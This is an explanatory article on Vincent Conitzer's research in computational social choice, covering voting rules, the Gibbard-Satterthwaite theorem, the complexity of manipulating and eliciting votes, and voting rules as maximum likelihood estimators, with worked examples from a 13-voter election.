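# Vincent Conitzer's research in computational social choice and its use in AI alignment

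## Voting as a computing problem, and Conitzer's work on it

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Most of its classical results come from economists and mathematicians and concern the properties of voting rules, such as whether a rule treats all voters alike or whether a candidate can lose by gaining support. Computational social choice uses the tools of computer science to study the same rules, including how much work it takes to run them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, has worked in this field since 2002, at first mostly with Tuomas Sandholm. His papers deal with how much to ask of voters, which rule to use to combine their answers, and whether voters can gain by misreporting what they want. In 2024, he and his co-authors applied social choice theory to AI systems that learn from the feedback of people who disagree.

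A voter who ranks 10 candidates picks one of 3,628,800 possible orders, and learning that order by asking the voter to compare two candidates at a time may take 22 questions or more. With 100 candidates, the figure is at least 525. Someone must then compute the winner. A spreadsheet is enough for most familiar rules, but Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairs of candidates as possible, and no known method for finding it stays fast as the number of candidates grows. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang note in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that computing a winner is hard only when there are many candidates. They are more interested in how hard it is for a dishonest voter to work out which false vote would help, a computation that the designer, unusually for computer science, wants to be slow.

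These demands are easy to overlook in an election for mayor, but they matter more in the settings that drew computer scientists to voting. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) traces those settings to a 1991 proposal by Ephrati and Rosenschein that software agents vote on the next step of a joint plan. In 2001, Dwork and colleagues built a web search engine that treated other search engines as the voters and web pages as the candidates. In this literature, a "candidate" is any option that a group can vote on.

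### One election under several rules

Suppose 13 voters rank three candidates, a, b and c:

- 3 voters rank c first, then a, then b
- 4 voters rank a first, then b, then c
- 6 voters rank b first, then a, then c

A profile is the full list of rankings, one per voter. A voting rule is a function that maps every possible profile to a winner or, in some versions, to a ranking.

Plurality gives a candidate one point for each first place. Veto gives one point for every place except last, so each voter effectively votes against one candidate. With m candidates, Borda gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. All three are scoring rules, each defined by a list of points that never increases from first place to last. For three candidates, the lists are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Single transferable vote (STV) instead eliminates the candidate with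 the fewest first places in each round and transfers each of that candidate's votes to the next remaining candidate on the ballot, until one candidate is left.

| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | 6 | 3 | b |
| Veto | 13 | 10 | 3 | a |
| Borda | 17 | 16 | 6 | a |
| STV, after c drops out | 7 | 6 | – | a |

A pairwise election compares two candidates by how many voters rank one above the other. A candidate who wins every pairwise election is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist of voting. Here that candidate is a, who beats b by 7 to 6 and c by 10 to 3. Plurality does not elect a because it counts only first-place votes.

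The other rules agree partly because of the profile used here, so their agreement does not show that they are good rules and plurality is a bad one. If three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, Borda elects b by 7 points to 6, although a majority of voters rank a first. The choice of rule therefore needs an argument, and Conitzer and Sandholm's treats votes as noisy evidence about a correct answer, which raises the question of how to collect the votes.

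The rules also differ in how much information they need. On the 13-voter profile, plurality needs only the 13 first choices, while STV also needs the second choices of three voters.

### Manipulation and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Under plurality, the three voters who like c best get b, their last choice. If all three name a first instead, a wins by 7 to 6 and they get their second choice. Misreporting one's preferences to get a better outcome is called manipulation. Many people would say the c voters were avoiding wasting their votes. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use "manipulation" as a technical term and grant that strategic voting may not be "manipulative" in the ordinary sense.

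Borda, which elected a, can be manipulated in a different way. The six b voters see a as b's only serious rival. If two of them move a from second place to last, a falls from 17 points to 15 and b wins with 16. But the a voters can do the same to b. If all four of them rank a, c, b and all six b voters rank b, c, a, the totals are 11 for a, 12 for b and 16 for c. Candidate c then wins, although 10 of the 13 voters put c last in their sincere rankings. Faliszewski and Procaccia open their survey with a fictional election of 209 voters in which the same kind of manipulation elects an option that only 7 voters wanted.

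One might hope to find a better rule. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved, independently, that the hope is mostly vain. In the form that Conitzer and Walsh give, their theorem applies to any voting rule that returns exactly one winner for every profile, that handles some number of candidates no smaller than three, and that lets voters hold any ranking at all. Such a rule must have at least one of these properties:

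1. It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose favourite wins under every profile.
2. It is imposing: at least one candidate wins under no profile.
3. It is manipulable: under some profile, some voter does better by misreporting.

Few organisations would accept a rule of the first two kinds, which leaves the third.

The theorem concerns a single voter acting alone. In the example above, more than one c voter had to switch, because if only one had switched to a, b would still have won by 6 to 5. Conitzer and Walsh give a smaller example. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b to a. The rule is plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three candidates tie and a, voter 3's last choice, wins. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins.

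Each condition is necessary. With two candidates, majority voting is safe from manipulation, because a false vote can only help the candidate the voter likes less. The 13-voter election shows why it also matters that voters may hold any ranking. If the candidates are placed on a line in the order c, a, b, as if they were low, medium and high tax rates, every voter in that election likes candidates less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. When all voters have them, nobody can manipulate a rule that orders the voters by their favourites and elects the favourite of the middle voter. Here the middle voter is the seventh, who favours a. But Conitzer and colleagues observe that the designer of an election can't be sure that preferences will fit this pattern, and that voters whose preferences don't fit it cannot vote honestly.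 Adding chance to the rule helps only to a limited extent. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a randomised rule that nobody can manipulate must be a lottery over rules of two types, those in which at most one person's vote counts and those in which at most two candidates can win.

The theorem leaves open how often a profitable lie exists and how hard it is to find. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed relying on that difficulty. A rule that could be manipulated in principle might still be safe in practice if computing the manipulation took too long. Conitzer and Sandholm took up the proposal in 2002 with software agents in mind. They reasoned that an expert needs to write a manipulation strategy only once and can then copy it to any number of agents, which have more computing power than people and, because they are anonymous, less reason to avoid manipulation.

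### What NP-complete means, and whether P versus NP is still open

Computer scientists judge whether a computation takes too long by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. They call a method fast if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of that size, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can be checked fast, given the right evidence. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painful but checking a finished grid takes seconds.

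Manipulation is the same kind of problem. Given everyone else's votes, is there a vote that makes a favoured candidate win? Anyone can check a proposed vote by running the voting rule. Finding one by trial means going through the possible rankings, of which there are 6 for three candidates and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty. There is often a shortcut; under plurality, the voter ranks the favoured candidate first and checks whether that candidate wins. For some other rules the question is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. One is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational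 Complexity, 2026).

NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case. Faliszewski and Procaccia give the example of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete but can be solved quickly by a simple method when the numbers are small. A proof that manipulating a voting rule is NP-complete therefore shows that some elections are hard to manipulate, but not whether a given election is.

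All such results also assume that P and NP are different classes, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote his post, although AI systems had just settled several related questions. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power cn, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. The number of steps in the new method, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), grows more slowly than that, though still much faster than any fixed power of n. It is therefore no longer safe to say that NP-complete problems "need exponential time". In practice nothing has changed, because the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search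 on every input that fits in the memory of any computer, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. The result does not imply P ≠ NP, and in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) Fortnow judges that it supplies no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. He expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more optimistic. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that he now feels such a proof "is not far", in part because OpenAI had also proved a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication requires, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A proof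 of P ≠ NP would change little for voting, because the hardness results would no longer depend on an unproved assumption but would still apply only to the worst case. Only a practical fast method for NP-complete problems would make them irrelevant, and hardly anyone expects one.

### Conitzer's career and the *Handbook*

Conitzer was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Sandholm, when they presented their first paper on manipulation at the 2002 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It studied elections with few candidates, where the earlier hardness results do not apply. Jérôme Lang, then in Toulouse, joined them for a sequel in 2003, and the three merged both papers into a journal article in 2007. Conitzer had finished his doctorate and moved to Duke University in 2006. There he and his doctoral student Lirong Xia studied elections in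 which only part of each ranking is known, and how hard it is to manipulate other voting rules. In 2009, they and Matthew Rognlie found that deciding who wins under STV is NP-complete under one natural way of treating ties between candidates due for elimination. Conitzer returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 as a professor and director of its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, and has also held a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

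The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2016, is the field's standard reference work. Felix Brandt, Conitzer, Ulle Endriss, Lang and Ariel Procaccia edited it. After an introduction, nine of its 19 chapters cover voting. Shorter parts cover the fair division of goods, the formation of coalitions, and further topics such as judgment aggregation, where a group votes on logically connected claims. Conitzer wrote chapter 6, on barriers to manipulation, with Toby Walsh.

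Before the *Handbook*, newcomers had to learn the subject from conference papers and partial surveys, which did not always agree on the basics. The 2007 article by Conitzer and colleagues uses the term "voting protocols" where others wrote "rules". It scores Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, as +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a tie and a loss, whereas Faliszewski and Procaccia use 1, ½ and 0, but both scales produce the same winners. More seriously, the article states the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without the condition that every candidate must be able to win. Taken literally, that version is false, because a rule that ignores all but two fixed candidates and holds a majority vote between them has no dictator and gives no voter a reason to lie. Chapter 6 of the *Handbook* includes the missing condition.

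## Collecting votes and choosing a rule to combine them

Most elections collect a complete ballot from everyone before counting begins. That is wasteful when voters need time to work out their preferences, or would rather keep some of them private. An organiser can instead ask a few voters at a time, or ask each voter for only part of a ranking, and stop once no further answers could change the winner. Computer scientists call this elicitation. In *Vote Elicitation* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard it is to do this well when the result must always match that of a full count.

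### When to stop and whom to ask

Under plurality, the organiser can stop as soon as the leader's margin exceeds the number of voters not yet asked. In the 13-voter election of the previous section, b has six first places, a has four and c has three. An organiser who asks the six b voters, two a voters and two c voters can then stop, because b leads 6 to 2 with three voters left. No smaller group is enough. But if a b voter comes last, all 13 must answer, because b leads a by only 5 to 4 before the last vote.

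Borda takes slightly more work. For each rival, the organiser assumes that every remaining voter will rank that rival first and the leader last. If the leader stays ahead in all these worst cases, the leader has won. Similar tests work for Copeland's rule, for approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, and for maximin, which scores candidates by their worst result in any pairwise election.

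STV has no such obvious worst case, because a vote can hurt the leader by keeping a third candidate in the race. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether the leader can still lose is NP-complete under STV, even with a single voter left to ask. Their proof starts from Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether one last voter can make a given candidate c win. They took an election of that kind with N known votes and added a new candidate h, along with N ballots that rank h first. The old ballots rank h last, except for one ballot with c first, which ranks h second.

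Now h has almost half the votes and always reaches the final round. If c has been eliminated, the ballot with h in second place has passed to h, who then has a majority. If c is the other finalist, all N old ballots count for c, and the last voter can decide the result. So h can lose only if the last voter could have made c win the old election, and a fast test for whether vote collection can stop would also quickly determine whether the last voter could have done so. Voters trying to keep h from winning, which is called destructive manipulation, face the same question.

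The proof needs elections with many candidates. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, points out that with a fixed number of candidates and equally weighted votes, a computer can try all the effectively different ways of completing the ballots. If votes have unequal weights, as shareholders' votes do, deciding whether collection can stop is hard for STV with as few as four candidates. Walsh also found that the difficulty can depend on what the organiser asks voters. Under the cup rule, a knockout tournament of pairwise elections, the decision is easy if the organiser collects whole ballots, but intractable with weighted votes and four or more candidates if the organiser collects single comparisons from many voters.

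Choosing whom to ask is harder still. Suppose the organiser has guessed every vote correctly and only wants to confirm the winner with as few ballots as possible. Six voters use approval voting, and all of them approve w. Two approve only w, and the other four each approve three rivals as well: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Four ballots can settle the election, but only if the organiser picks the two voters who approve only w and the two who also approve {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Then w has four approvals and each rival has one, so the two missing ballots can bring a rival to three at most. Any other four ballots leave some rival with at least two approvals and a chance to tie.

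The task was to find lists that together name each rival exactly once. With many voters and candidates, this is a standard NP-complete problem, and Conitzer and Sandholm used it to show that choosing whom to ask is NP-complete for approval, Borda, Copeland and maximin. Plurality is the exception. Under plurality, the organiser first asks the expected winner's supporters, then asks one supporter of each other candidate in rotation. This method produced the group of ten above.

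### What voters learn from being asked

Asking voters in sequence also allows forms of manipulation that aren't possible in a simultaneous vote. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of an approval election with three voters and random tie-breaking. Voter 1 is equally likely to approve only a or only c. Voter 2 is equally likely to approve only c or both b and c. Voter 3 values a at 1, b at ¼ and c at 0. An honest vote approves only candidates the voter values at ½ or more, so voter 3's honest vote approves only a.

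If all three vote at once, voter 3 does best by voting honestly. Approving b as well changes the result only when voter 2 approves b and c, and in those cases it gives voter 3 an average of 3/8, compared with 1/2 for an honest vote. But the quickest way to find the winner is to ask voter 1 first, then voter 2 if voter 1 chose c, or voter 3 if voter 1 chose a. If voter 3 is asked last, they can infer that voter 1 chose c and that voter 2 approved b and c, since otherwise c would already have won. An honest vote would then elect c, which is worth nothing to voter 3, while approving b as well would produce a tie between b and c, worth 1/8.

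The remedy is to control what voters can infer. If the organiser collects whole ballots, voters must learn nothing except that their turn has come. Conitzer and Sandholm admit this is difficult, because the timing of the question is itself a clue. If the organiser asks for ballots piece by piece, the choice of the next question can also leak information. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore propose "nondivulging" policies, under which the next question to a voter depends only on that voter's own earlier answers, although whether the voter is asked it at all may still depend on other people. A voter can then plan every answer in advance, as on an ordinary ballot, so the sequence adds no new opportunities for strategic voting, provided that nothing else leaks. The opportunities that already exist under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem remain, and the organiser may have to ask more questions than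 under an unrestricted policy.

### How much voters must communicate

With 16 candidates, a voter can name a first choice in 4 bits (2^4 = 16), while a full ranking takes about 44. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2005), Conitzer and Sandholm measured how many bits voters must send in total under each voting rule, in the worst case and with the best possible sequence of questions. From least to most communication, the rules are plurality, plurality with a runoff, STV, Condorcet (finding the Condorcet winner, if there is one), approval, Bucklin, cup, maximin, Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs. Bucklin's rule looks for the candidate whom a majority of voters place among their top k, for the smallest k that works. Ranked pairs accepts the results of pairwise elections in order, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

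For n voters and m candidates, the main classes are these, with logarithms to base 2:

| Rules | Total bits grow in proportion to | That expression for one voter and 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | n log m | 10 |
| STV | n (log m)² | 100 |
| Bucklin, cup | nm | 1,024 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | 10,240 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it gives proportions rather than actual bit counts. With 16 candidates, the expressions for STV and Bucklin are equal, and their order matters only for longer lists. For Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs, no method of questioning voters improves on asking for full rankings by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

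In the procedure for STV, everyone names a first choice, and when a candidate is eliminated, only that candidate's supporters name their next choice. With n voters and m candidates, a candidate who comes last among the j remaining has at most n/j supporters, so the number of follow-up answers is at most n/m + n/(m − 1) + … + n/3, which grows like n log m. Each answer takes log m bits, so the total grows like n(log m)². In 2005 Conitzer and Sandholm proved only that n log m bits were necessary. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) closed the gap by showing that this procedure is the best possible, up to a constant factor.

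Their proof uses a large collection of profiles that all elect the same candidate. For any two of them, combining some ballots from one with the rest from the other can produce a different winner. The voters' answers must therefore differ between any two of these profiles. Otherwise, the mixed profile would produce the same answers too, and the organiser would announce the wrong winner for it. Telling so many profiles apart takes on the order of n (log m)² bits. De Panafieu and colleagues recommend building the procedure into online voting platforms, but concede that it is unrealistic for large political elections because voters would have to stay connected or come back when prompted.

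### Fewer questions when preferences are single-peaked

Preferences are easier to collect when they have a known structure. Conitzer's 2009 paper *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* considers voters who all have single-peaked preferences along the same line of candidates and who answer questions of the form "do you prefer x to y?". An organiser who knows the line first finds a voter's favourite by repeatedly halving the line, comparing two neighbours in the middle to learn which half contains the favourite. Each next candidate in the ranking must then be the nearest remaining one on the left or on the right, and one question decides which.

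The whole ranking takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log m⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 10 candidates this is 12 questions, and for 100 it is 105, compared with the 22 and 525 that unrestricted rankings may require. An organiser who wants only the Condorcet winner can stop after finding each voter's favourite, because the middle voter's favourite wins every pairwise election. With 100 candidates, finding each favourite takes at most 7 questions.

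If nobody knows the candidates' order on the line, one complete ranking from another voter is enough to keep the number of questions proportional to m, the number of candidates. The two voters necessarily rank the candidates between their favourites in opposite orders, so that part of the new voter's ranking needs no further sorting, and the known ranking guides the placement of the rest. This method takes at most 4m − 6 questions, or 394 for 100 candidates. For 10 candidates the limit is 34, which is worse than ordinary sorting. The organiser knows nothing about the first voter, so that voter's ranking always takes as many questions as ordinary sorting.

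All of this depends on preferences being single-peaked. Conitzer knew of no empirical study of how often they are. He thought the assumption more plausible for votes on a number, such as the size of a budget, than for political elections, where a candidate may be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. The assumption also doesn't make every rule easy to handle. Walsh showed that deciding whether to stop asking voters for their preferences can still be intractable under STV with weighted votes, even with three candidates on a known line.

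### Votes as interests and votes as evidence

Which rule should combine the votes depends on what the votes express. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) contrasts two views. In the first, voters want different things, and the election is a way to reach a compromise. In the second, some candidates are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, and each vote is a fallible judgement about which they are. The election is then a way to estimate a correct outcome from noisy evidence. Search engines that rank web pages for the same query fit the second view fairly well, since some pages are more relevant than others and no engine can measure relevance directly.

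Condorcet developed a version of the evidence view in 1785. He assumed that a voter ranks any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability p above ½, independently for each pair. An assumption like this about how votes depend on the truth is called a noise model. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the outcome that makes the observed votes most probable. Condorcet found the MLE for two and three candidates. Two centuries later, Peyton Young found it for any number of candidates and showed that it coincides with the result of Kemeny's rule.

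Each pairwise comparison on which a vote agrees with the ranking assumed to be correct multiplies the probability of the votes by p, and each disagreement multiplies it by 1 − p. Since p is larger than 1 − p, the votes are most probable under the ranking with the most agreements, which is the ranking Kemeny's rule chooses. In the 13-voter election, the ranking a, b, c agrees with the votes on 27 of 39 comparisons, and the runner-up b, a, c agrees on 26. With p = 0.6, the votes are only 1.5 times as probable under a, b, c as under b, a, c, so they are weak evidence for a, b, c.

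### Which common rules are maximum likelihood estimators

Conitzer and Sandholm started from the voting rules that people use and looked for a noise model that would justify each, rather than starting from a noise model and deriving a rule. They required that votes be independent once the correct outcome is fixed, and that every voter have the same probabilities of error.

Every scoring rule picks the most probable winner under some model of how votes arise. Suppose that, if w is the correct winner, the probability of a vote is proportional to 2 to the power of the points it gives w. With Borda and three candidates, a vote has weight 4 if it puts w first, 2 if second and 1 if last. There are two possible votes of each kind, so the weights add up to 14 and each vote has probability 2/7, 1/7 or 1/14. Multiplying over all voters gives 2 to the power of w's total score, times a constant that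 is the same for every candidate, so the most probable winner is the candidate with the highest score. In the 13-voter election, where a has 17 Borda points and b has 16, the votes are twice as probable if a is the correct winner as if b is. A similar construction works when the outcome is a whole ranking.

Conitzer and Sandholm used a consistency test to show that a rule is not an MLE. Suppose outcome s is the best explanation of each of two groups of votes. Because votes are independent, the probability of both groups together is the product of their separate probabilities. Both factors are largest at s, so the product is too. A rule that picks s for each group but a different outcome for the two combined therefore can't be an MLE under any noise model of this kind.

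STV fails the test as a way of picking a winner. It elects a in the 13-voter election, and it also elects a in a second group of 13 votes that is identical except that b and c have swapped places everywhere. When the two groups are combined, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so STV eliminates a first, even though a would beat either rival by 17 to 9 in a pairwise election.

As a way of producing a ranking, STV escapes the test, because the two groups give different rankings: a, b, c and a, c, b. If STV does give the same ranking for two groups, the same candidate comes last in both, then the same candidate comes next to last, and so on, and the combined votes give that ranking again. The full classification looks like this:

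| Rule | MLE of the correct winner? | MLE of the correct ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, including plurality, Borda and veto | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrids that pick the winner with a scoring rule and order the rest with, say, Copeland | Yes | No |
| STV | No | Yes, if the number of votes is bounded |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | No | No |

A "yes" in the table is a weak recommendation, since plurality gets two and its noise model is hard to believe. With three candidates, the same construction gives each vote that ranks the best candidate, w, first a probability of 1/4 and every other vote 1/8. A voter who fails to recognise the best candidate is just as likely to put that candidate last as second. Under veto's model, voters are equally likely to put the best candidate first or second. Borda's model, in which each step down the ballot halves the probability, seems more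 natural for most kinds of judgement. The classification is useful for arguing about rules. Plurality and Borda disagree about the 13-voter election because they correspond to different assumptions about the mistakes voters make, which one could check with enough past cases. Conitzer and Sandholm note that someone who finds a noise model unreasonable can fix it and so arrive at a better rule.

The conclusion that a rule is not an MLE also depends on the assumption that votes are independent. Without it, every rule is an MLE, because one can choose a model in which, given the correct outcome, any profile on which the rule would choose something else has probability zero. That model is implausible, but complete independence is a strong assumption too, since voters read the same newspapers and search engines may draw on the same signals. The 2005 paper leaves open whether allowing some milder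 form of dependence would make rules such as Copeland MLEs.

### What later work changed

The table's qualification on STV comes from *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2009), in which Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia characterised all the ranking rules that treat candidates alike and have a noise model. These are the rules in which each vote gives a number of points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum, so the points can be the logarithms of the probabilities. Raising 2 to the power of the points converts them back. Kemeny's rule fits this description because each vote gives a ranking one point for every pair of candidates on which they agree. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) uses the theorem to give a noise model to a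 newer variant of Kemeny's rule that also uses comparisons among larger sets of candidates.

The 2005 noise model for STV makes a vote less probable each time it counts for a candidate who is about to be eliminated, with much heavier penalties in earlier rounds. How much heavier they need to be depends on the number of votes. If the penalty factors are 1/1,000 in the first round and 1/2 in the second, ten second-round penalties outweigh one from the first, and the model's estimate can differ from STV's ranking. Suitable factors exist for any fixed limit on the number of votes, but Conitzer and colleagues proved that no noise model works for every number of votes.

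Their argument depends on how STV handles ties. Any rule that scores rankings must behave continuously as the proportions of votes change, and STV can do this only if every ranking that some way of breaking ties could produce counts as a winner. They show that this version of STV is inconsistent by giving two profiles of six votes each. For each profile, it returns five of the six possible rankings of three candidates. The two sets share four rankings, so a consistent rule would return those four for the combined votes, but this version returns all six. The limit hardly matters in practice, since every real election has a bounded number of voters. They conjectured that every rule that is consistent, continuous and treats candidates equally has a noise model, which would parallel a theorem that Smith and Young proved in the 1970s for rules that pick winners.

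All of these models assume that every voter has submitted a complete ranking, but an organiser who stops asking early won't have complete rankings. Xia and Conitzer (2011) removed that assumption in *A maximum likelihood approach towards aggregating partial orders*. In their model, each pair of candidates on a ballot is independently ranked one way, the other way, or not at all. The resulting rules, which include Kemeny and Borda, give points for pairwise comparisons. When the outcome is a single winner, Borda is the only one of these rules that treats all candidates alike. People who compare an AI system's answers two at a time also supply incomplete rankings, and developers usually fit a reward model to them by maximum likelihood.

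## Testing whether a rule can be manipulated

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed protecting elections from manipulation with voting rules that make a helpful lie hard to compute. They also found that many rules lack this protection, because a single voter who has seen all the other ballots can easily work out whether such a lie exists. Under these rules, a voter who wants b to win ranks b first, then fills each lower position with any remaining candidate who can be placed there without beating b. If no remaining candidate can fill a position, no ballot will make b win.

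Under Borda, one of the six b voters in the 13-voter election can use the method to make b tie with a. The other 12 ballots give a 16 points, b 14 and c 6. Ranking b first brings b to 16. Ranking a second would bring a to 17, so the voter ranks c second and a last. The method works whenever the rule elects the candidate with the highest score and ranking a candidate above more rivals never lowers that candidate's score. According to Conitzer and Walsh, that covers plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin. But Bartholdi and colleagues found an NP-complete case, a variant of Copeland that adds up the Copeland scores of the rivals a candidate defeats. Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem on STV followed in 1991.

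Both hardness proofs need the number of candidates to grow without limit. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), objected that most elections have few candidates and many voters. With three candidates, a lone voter has only six ballots to try. A coalition also has a manageable number of options if all votes count equally, because only the number of members casting each ballot matters. Ten members would have 3,003 combinations to check, compared with about 60 million if it mattered who cast which ballot.

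### Coalitions with weighted votes

When votes are weighted, it matters who casts which ballot. Shareholders have weighted votes, and so do parties that vote as blocs in a parliament. In coalitional weighted manipulation, the coalition knows its members' weights and everyone else's ballots. The problem is to decide whether the coalition can make a chosen candidate win (the constructive version) or stop a disliked candidate from winning (the destructive version).

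Veto gives the simplest example. Suppose the other voters have cast 7 vetoes against a and none against b or c, and the coalition wants a to win. Its members have weights 6, 2, 4 and 4. They won't veto a, so they must divide 16 vetoes between b and c. If the members with weights 6 and 2 veto b and the other two veto c, both rivals have 8 vetoes and a wins with 7. If the weights are instead 10, 2, 2 and 2, the most even split is 10 to 6, and the candidate with 6 vetoes beats a.

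The same construction works for any list of whole numbers with an even sum. The coalition's weights are double the numbers in the list, and candidate a starts with one veto fewer than the list's sum. Then a can win exactly when the list splits into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so manipulating veto is too. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that manipulation is easy when the weights are small. A coalition with a combined weight of a million can go through its members one by one and keep a list of the totals they can reach, which never has more than about a million entries.

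### How many candidates make a rule hard

In their 2007 article, Conitzer and colleagues worked out the exact number of candidates at which each rule becomes NP-complete to manipulate with weighted votes:

| Rule | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| STV, plurality with runoff | 3 | 3 |
| Borda, veto | 3 | never |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 | never |
| Cup, schedule drawn after the vote | 7 | not classified |
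| Cup with a known schedule, plurality | never | never |

Conitzer and his co-authors prefer rules that become hard to manipulate with fewer candidates. By this measure, plurality and the ordinary cup are the easiest rules to manipulate, and STV and plurality with runoff are the hardest. Some of the results depend on details such as how ties for first place are treated. With three candidates and pairwise ties worth half a point, manipulating Copeland is easy if the coalition needs its candidate to win outright, but NP-complete if a shared first place is enough.

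Destructive manipulation, in which a coalition tries to keep a candidate h from winning, is easy for most rules. The coalition needs to test only one plan per rival, in which every member ranks that rival first and h last. For the same reason, it is easy to tell when vote collection can stop.

Under STV, this can backfire. Suppose 24 voters rank a, h, b, another 24 rank b, h, a, and 31 rank h, a, b. The coalition again has weights 6, 2, 4 and 4. If all its members put a first, b is eliminated with 24 votes. Those votes pass to h, who beats a by 55 to 40. The coalition can stop h only by eliminating h in the first round, which requires 32 votes each for a and b. It must therefore split its weight 8 to 8, which is the partition problem again.

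The *Handbook* chapter extends the classification to 15 rules and leaves one case open, destructive manipulation of ranked pairs with weighted votes and four or more candidates, which still seems to be unresolved. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) covers the constructive version, which is NP-complete with five or more candidates. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) adds hardness results for ranked pairs, but they concern control, where someone changes the set of candidates or voters.

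Schulze's rule compares candidates through chains of pairwise elections. In *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting*, Müller and Kosub (2018) gave a fast method for manipulating it that works for weighted coalitions of any size and any number of candidates. Researchers still apply the test to new rules. *Skating System Unveiled* (2025) shows, by another reduction from partition, that manipulating the scoring system used in ballroom tournaments is NP-complete with four candidates.

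### A single voter who has to guess

Few manipulators know everyone else's ballot, so Conitzer and colleagues extended their results to a single voter who has an ordinary vote and knows only the probabilities of the other ballots. In the veto example, the 7 vetoes against a remain, but blocs of 6, 2, 4 and 4 voters replace the coalition, and everyone in a bloc casts the same random ballot. Candidate a can win only if the blocs can split evenly between b and c, so deciding whether a has any chance of winning means solving partition. The argument works for Borda, veto, STV, plurality with runoff and maximin, and a variant covers Copeland.

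Computing a candidate's odds is hard here, but that isn't the same problem as choosing a ballot. For most of these rules, the proof makes the blocs so large that the extra voter can't affect the result. The difference is clearest under approval voting, where computing a candidate's chance is also hard, yet a voter who wants only p to win should approve p and nobody else. Conitzer and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that a voter who can either secure a tolerable candidate or gamble on a favourite does need to know the favourite's chance. They sketch this argument but don't prove it as a theorem.

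### Adding a preround

If existing rules are too easy to manipulate, a designer can try to make them harder. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003), proposed one extra round before the count. The organiser pairs off the candidates, the loser of each pairwise election drops out, and the original rule chooses among the survivors. In the 13-voter election, plurality with a preround elects a instead of b, whichever two candidates meet. The tweak makes plurality, Borda and maximin hard to manipulate even for a single voter with an ordinary vote and full knowledge of the other ballots. How hard depends on when the organiser fixes the pairings:

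- If voters know the pairings in advance, manipulation is NP-complete. Suppose the other ballots leave 20 pairs exactly tied. The manipulator's ballot then decides each of them separately and can produce about a million different sets of survivors.
- If the organiser draws the pairings after the vote, manipulation is #P-hard. #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has, and here the manipulator must in effect count the pairings under which the favourite wins.
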